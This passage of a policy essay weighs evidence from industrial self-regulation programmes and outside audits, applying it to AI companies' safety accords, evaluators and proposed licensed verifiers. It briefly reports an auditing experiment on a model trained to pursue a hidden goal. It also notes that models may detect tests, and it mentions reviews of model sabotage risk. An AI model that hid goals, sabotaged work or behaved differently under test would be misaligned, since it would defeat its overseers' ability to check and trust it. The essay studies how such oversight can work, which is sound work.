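- They compared each company with itself over time, which removes any difference that stays constant. On this test, membership had no significant effect.

The second method handles self-selection better, but it relies on the few companies that joined or left during the study. King and Lenox are fairly confident that the programme didn't speed up improvement, and more cautious about saying it slowed improvement. Emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a company could have published a truthful chart of its falling pollution since joining even if the programme had contributed nothing.

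Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, looked instead for reasons to join the programme that were unrelated to the plant whose pollution they were measuring. For example, if a company joins because its New Jersey plant is under pressure from local regulators, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member, for a reason unrelated to conditions in Louisiana. If many such plants pollute either more or less than comparable plants outside the programme, membership is probably the cause. This assumes that cleaner technology in New Jersey doesn't spread to Louisiana, which the researchers could test only indirectly.

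The final version of their study, published in 2013, covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. An early draft with fewer plants also found no average reduction, but it found a smaller increase, of 7% to 9%, and only in some versions of the analysis. The figure evidently depends on the data and the method. The draft credited the programme with reducing pollution, relative to plant size, at a small group of plants, but found significant increases at a much larger group.

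The same researchers found a much better result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. When the researchers instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents, which would be a reduction of about 15% from the same starting rate. Both methods suggest that the programme reduced accidents, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

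One likely reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, injures its workers and makes the news, while legal emissions mostly affect the neighbours. If AI companies respond in the same way, self-regulation should work better against break-ins and deleted files than against failures to give users a crisis line.

From 2005 the association required outside certification, as critics had wanted. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. These results don't rule out a small benefit.

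The certifiers' task may explain the disappointing results. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an early draft of the emissions study, explains that certification required a company to have a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but not to meet any particular level of emissions. The engineers in Gujarat measured the pollution itself. Anthropic's outside check on whether it followed its own procedures is closer to the chemical industry's version. The chemical industry's programme may also have had little left to add, because the law covered 75% of its original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988.

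### The nuclear operators' inspectors

The usual example of successful self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear operators founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspection teams, which include experienced staff from other operators, spend time at a plant and grade how well it is run. Chief executives can see how they compare with their peers. The industry's mutual insurer also takes the grades into account, so a bad grade can cost an operator money as well as embarrass its chief executive.

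INPO could also turn to a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the commission its assessment of a member. The commission could then carry out its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, the political scientist whose 1994 book is the main study of INPO, called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Operators knew that if they ignored their peers, the commission might inspect them.

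Rees, who knew INPO in detail, judged that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The evidence is weaker than for Gujarat or Responsible Care because there was no comparison group. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that when almost every company in an industry joins a programme at the same time, the programme's effect is hard to identify. Nuclear plants might have become safer after Three Mile Island even without INPO, because of stricter regulation and operators' alarm at the accident.

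The nuclear operators also had less reason to cut corners than AI companies do, because there were few of them and government regulation limited competition between them. A utility that shut a reactor for repairs lost money, but it didn't have to worry that a competitor would get ahead during the shutdown.

### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

Responsible Care and INPO are single cases, but *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) compares many facilities subject to the US Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. It examines which facilities complied better with the law after promising to regulate themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor compliance record.

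*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a companion study by Toffel and Short, found that facilities that committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution afterwards. The improvement was clear among facilities with clean records but not among those with worse ones, so self-policing seems to help most at the facilities regulators were already least worried about.

The finding about threats seems to conflict with the argument that self-regulation needs a government threat behind it. Short and Toffel explain the finding by companies' motives. A company that volunteers may believe in what it is doing, while one that promises under threat may only want the threat to go away. Regulators may also have threatened the facilities they already distrusted, although the researchers considered past compliance separately. Neither explanation makes penalties unnecessary, and the researchers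 conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement. Ruvinsky, in *Virtue or Else*, sums up the lesson as regulators' "watchful eyes more than their shaking fists", and quotes Short's suggestion that activists can provide extra surveillance.

The companion study also found that regulators reduced their scrutiny of facilities that promised to police themselves. This frees inspectors to focus on worse offenders, but it removes some of the surveillance that made companies keep their promises. Legislators who are lenient with AI companies that have good safety frameworks would run the same risk.

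### Which conditions AI meets

Five conditions often come up in explanations of why self-regulation succeeds. The three programmes met them to different degrees.

| | Gujarat's new audits | Responsible Care | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable harm | Emissions, with repeat measurements | Emissions, in reports required by law | Grades from inspectors; accidents too rare to count |
| Few firms | No, 473 plants | No, 130 to 160 members | Yes |
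| Shared fate | No clear sign | Shared reputation | One accident could threaten them all |
| Credible sanctions | Regulator can cut off power | No expulsions by 2000 | Regulator can close a plant |
| Stable technology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Fewer false reports, less pollution | No average reduction in pollution, fewer accidents | Favourable, but without a comparison group |

Three cases can't settle which conditions matter most, but the presence or absence of credible sanctions fits the results best. Responsible Care had good measurements but failed to reduce average pollution because the association didn't act on them. In Gujarat, where audits were compulsory, the number of firms didn't need to be small. A small number probably matters more when companies have to police one another.

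AI companies face some credible sanctions, but outsiders do little routine checking. The European Commission can have a model withdrawn, which resembles the power to close a plant. California's largest fine for a single violation is tiny for the companies it covers, and the state relies mainly on what they report. King and Lenox note that competition law often limits the penalties an industry can impose on its members, which could make it hard for AI companies to jointly penalise a reckless rival.

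Most harm from AI systems is hard to measure, apart from cases such as car crashes. The Gujarat experiment suggests a partial solution, because its auditors measured smoke and waste water instead of counting the people who fell ill. An auditor could similarly measure how often a chatbot fails to mention the crisis line in long conversations, and a second tester could repeat a random fifth of the measurements. Both would have to test the same version, because an unannounced update between the two tests could change the results.

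The AI industry better meets the condition of having **few firms**, at least at the frontier. Only about a dozen companies had published safety frameworks by 2025. But anyone can download an open model or build a counselling app on someone else's model without the kind of licence a nuclear operator needs to open a plant. Peer inspection among the leading developers would miss most of those products.

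AI companies share a fate only partly. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, observes that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. A disaster involving one chatbot could bring strict laws for all of them, and OpenAI's break-in did prompt Anthropic to search its own records. But a smaller scandal may just send customers to a competitor. King and Lenox add that chemical companies were protecting a shared reputation, which a trade association can also improve through publicity. An AI industry group could likewise rely on publicity instead of improving its members' conduct.

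**Stable technology** is the condition AI most clearly fails to meet. All three programmes had it, so they offer no evidence of what happens without it. The engineers in Gujarat could use the same methods to measure the same pollutants for two years, whereas tests of AI models can become outdated within months. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports that more effective programmes include forums for negotiating new rules. Such forums would help AI companies agree on new tests, but would also give them regular chances to weaken the rules.

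Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its cleaning equipment on the day and switch it off afterwards. The engineers came unannounced. An AI model may detect a test without any warning from its developer, so an unannounced test would also have to resemble ordinary use.

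## Outside review of AI companies

An unannounced test needs a tester who doesn't depend on the company's permission, but AI companies invite most of their outside reviewers. How much these reviewers can tell the public depends on who chooses them, who pays them, what they may see, who controls publication and what happens if the result is bad.

| | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | What the reviewer sees | Who controls publication | After a bad result |
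|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who test a product on their own initiative | The researchers | Their university or funder | What any customer sees | The researchers | Bad publicity |
| Review of Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic, with its trust's approval | The policy doesn't specify | Nearly the whole report | The reviewer, except for confidential details | Nothing automatic |
| Auditor under the White House accord | The company | The company | Not specified | Not specified | A board committee should make sure the company fixes the problem |
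| New York City's audits of hiring software | The employer or the software's seller | The employer or the seller | Data on which applicants the software favours | The employer, which must publish a summary | Nothing automatic |

Reviewers often have to trade independence for access. Researchers who test a public app without permission can publish what they like, but they can't read the company's records. Reviewers the company lets in may see those records, but they have a reason to avoid offending it.

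### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed a two-page accord with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, both in training and in use. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
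2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this, receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. The accord leaves open whether these steps should later become law.

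The safety accord that Trump and six AI companies signed contains no penalty. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies had already taken or promised some of the accord's steps. It quotes Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, who thinks that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks.

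The accord could still improve on what the companies had before. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI and Meta a score of 0% for internal audit in 2025, and a working second layer would fill that gap.

The signatories set the first deadlines on December 3, at a meeting with the government's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

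| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | If possible, have a committee of independent directors check that the company is following the accord |

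The last step is the weakest. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim to" hold the meeting by then.

The companies may hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards exist, and they will write those standards themselves. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the four layers requires a company to publish the audit results. By February 2027 the public may therefore know that each company has an auditor and a committee, but not what the auditor found. An auditor could also ignore the missing crisis line, because the accord doesn't mention users in distress.

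### Who reviews Anthropic's risk reports

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve formal reviewers of the company's risk reports and to request a review. The trust can reject a reviewer who seems too friendly to the company, but Anthropic still proposes the names.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a full outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information that readers need to judge the overall risk. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each decide that the public version leaves out such information. Anthropic announced in November that it had met the research threshold, so its next report will probably need a full review. That report is due by February 2027, six months after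 the August report.

The reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it. Anthropic may remove from the reviewer's copy only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights, and it asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. The comments should cover the quality of the reasoning, any disagreement about the risk and whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them.

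The weak point is the timing, because the reviewer normally gets the report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the outside review before the board and the trust do theirs. Even then, the policy wouldn't require the company to follow the reviewer's advice, so a harsh review would matter mainly because employees, customers and legislators could read it.

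The policy also limits conflicts of interest. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their managers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people and their managers also may not have a relative, partner or housemate who works there. The organisation's income, reputation and success should not depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with it.

### Evaluators with an employee's access

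A reviewer who reads only a finished report sees the evidence the company chose to include. In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that this access had begun with a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

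METR's practice has been to take no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Accenture has a more obvious commercial interest because it also helps businesses adopt Claude. It is far too large to need Anthropic's business to survive, but a harsh finding could damage a profitable partnership.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

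Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally count as conflicted. Anthropic's rules for reviewers of risk reports exclude current partners and housemates but not friends, and they don't mention former partners. Still, METR's disclosure lets readers take these ties into account.

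OpenAI made a smaller change on November 16, when it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers the assessors good choices but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. OpenAI says that the agreements meet its commitments under the White House accord. Both could be right, since the accord doesn't specify how much access evaluators must get. The assessors will also need help from OpenAI's staff, who know that the company dismissed METR's technical contact.

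An experiment suggests that reviewers can discover more when they have more access. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to pursue a hidden goal. Four teams who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model messages as a customer would, failed. The experiment was small, with only four teams and one model, but the result is consistent with the case for letting reviewers see more than the finished product.

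### What reviews have found and changed

The clearest record of a company acting on outside advice comes from August 2025, when OpenAI released the weights of two models called gpt-oss. Before the release, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make the models through further training, and METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the tests. According to OpenAI's model card, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they considered most urgent. OpenAI ran new experiments as a result. Getting this advice before the release was important because a company can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. However, OpenAI itself counted which recommendations it had acted on, and better tests don't by themselves make a model safer.

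METR also evaluated GPT-5 that month and concluded that the model was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk through the dangers METR had examined. METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication, which was not required for any other report on METR's website. Readers can't tell whether this review changed anything important, so they have less reason to trust the reassuring result, even if OpenAI removed nothing.

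In its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in October 2025, METR agreed with the company that the risk of sabotage by its models was very low but not zero, though it disagreed with parts of the argument. When METR reviewed the August 2026 report, most of its relevant researchers leaned towards Anthropic's view that the company's models had not yet crossed the threshold for automated AI research. There is no public evidence that this review influenced Anthropic's decision in November that it had met the threshold.

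When reviewers agree with a company, the company may be right, or the reviewers may have relied on evidence with the same gaps as the company's own. One way to find out would be to put known errors into a practice report and count how many the reviewers catch. If one team finds nine out of ten errors and another finds three, the first team's approval of a real report deserves much more weight.

Preparing for a review can also be useful. While collecting records for METR, Anthropic found the break-in that its July search had missed.

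### Companies named in a public audit

Researchers who have no agreement with a company can sometimes influence it too. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

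Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. They added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't named.

| Errors on darker-skinned women | First audit, 2017 data | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ (named) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM (named) | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft (named) | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon (not named) | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos (not named) | Not tested | 22.5% |

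The comparison is limited because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they might also have improved, from a worse start. But IBM, which improved least of the named companies, cut its error rate by 17.7 percentage points. To have improved as much, Amazon would have needed an initial error rate of about 49%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Amazon therefore probably improved less than any of the named companies.

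The researchers didn't choose at random which companies to name, so other differences between the companies could explain part of the result. The named companies also knew which test they had failed and may have worked on that weakness. Later research makes this a serious concern. *Two-Face* (Jaiswal, Duggirala and colleagues, 2022) tested commercial face-analysis systems on celebrity photographs from an earlier audit. Accuracy had since fallen on some tasks, and bias had increased on some, including guessing age. Distorting the photographs made the errors still more unequal.

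Some companies later withdrew products. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition in June 2020, and Amazon suspended police use of its system the same month. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the software features that estimated people's gender and age. The audits probably contributed, but the 2020 decisions came during nationwide protests over police violence, so the effect of the audits is hard to separate from that of the protests.

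This is still some of the best evidence that an outside audit can change how an AI system behaves. It worked without the companies' invitation because anyone could buy access and check the systems' responses against known correct answers. A chatbot's reply to someone in distress can't be scored so simply, and several AI companies' terms of service may now discourage similar tests.

### New York City's hiring law

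New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use the software.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which compares how often the software favours each group. If it selects 30% of the women who apply and 50% of the men, then:

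impact ratio for women = 30% ÷ 50% = 0.6

Under a common guideline in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish the 0.6, keep using the software and be in compliance, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit summaries from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13.

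The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, which covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. If 5% of the 391 used such software, nearly all of those would have complied, but if half did, only about 9% would have. Outsiders can't tell how many used it, so the researchers call the result "null compliance". An employer with a poor ratio also has a reason not to publish it, because rejected applicants could use it in a discrimination lawsuit.

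The city's enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department responsible for the law. The department had received only two complaints about hiring software in two years. When the Comptroller's auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% of their complaints about such software didn't reach the right place. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

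That comparison is better evidence about enforcement than the number of complaints, because both sets of inspectors looked at the same companies. Rejected applicants rarely know that software ranked them, so few can complain about it. Neither study measured whether hiring became fairer. A law that requires audits of AI companies could fail in the same way if the companies decide whether it applies to them and the authority waits for complaints.

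### Licensed verifiers and the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a proposed American law, would introduce licensed independent verifiers to check AI companies. Its supporters include Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for this model. He and Gillian Hadfield have argued that AI companies shouldn't grade their own work.

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had set out the general idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their design, a government decides what result companies must achieve and licenses private bodies to work out how. Companies must hire one of these bodies, and the government can revoke the licence of any that does the job badly.

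For chatbots, the government might set a limit on how often a system may fail to offer a crisis line when a user needs one. The verifiers would design the tests and update them as models change, which they could probably do faster than a legislature. They could also pay experts more than a public agency can. A company that disliked its verifier's findings couldn't replace that verifier with an unlicensed firm.

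Capture is the most serious objection. If companies choose their verifier, they can look for a lenient one, as the factories in Gujarat did. The threat of losing a licence works against this, but its strength depends on how many clients a verifier has. Take a verifier with five clients that each pay $4 million a year. If it fails one of them, that client leaves and the verifier keeps $16 million. If it wrongly passes the client, it keeps $20 million unless the government finds out and revokes its licence. With a probability *q* of that happening, its expected income is:

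(1 − *q*) × 20

This exceeds 16 whenever *q* is below 0.2, so the government has to catch at least one in five lenient decisions for an honest verifier to expect to earn as much as a lenient one. The government has to catch at least half if the verifier has two clients, and if it has only one, leniency never lowers its expected earnings. These numbers are invented, and they leave out reputation and conscience. There are only about a dozen leading developers, so most verifiers would have few clients. The problem would be smaller if the government assigned verifiers, because a company could no longer switch to another one after a bad result.

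The cost of outside review matters less for the largest developers, which spend billions of dollars on computing, but it could exclude smaller ones. Legislators could limit the duty to companies above a certain revenue, as California does with its requirement for safety frameworks.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. A verifier needs to know a company's training methods and the weaknesses in its safeguards, and each person who learns them could leak them. But if the verifier publishes only a pass or a fail, the public has to trust the verifier as it now has to trust the company. Anthropic's rules for reviewers are a possible compromise because they protect confidential details but let reviewers publish their reasoning and object to redactions.

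There are also few people who can do the work. Anthropic acknowledges that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for reviewing reports like its own. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the science of evaluation and the evaluators' independence. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for testing them. Licensing verifiers can't make up for the lack of a good method, because a licence can show at most that a verifier followed the accepted one.

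The small number of experts also makes it harder to establish that evaluators are neutral. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Gyges fears that METR is too close to Anthropic to be strict, while a critic of effective altruism might expect METR to exaggerate the danger. Publishing the tests and evidence would help readers judge either complaint.

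METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If a handful of organisations like it verified the whole industry, revoking one licence could leave several companies without a verifier, so the government might hesitate to do it. That would lower *q* in the example above and make leniency more profitable. The government could repeat some of the tests itself, as the engineers in Gujarat did, but it would have to hire from the same small group of experts.
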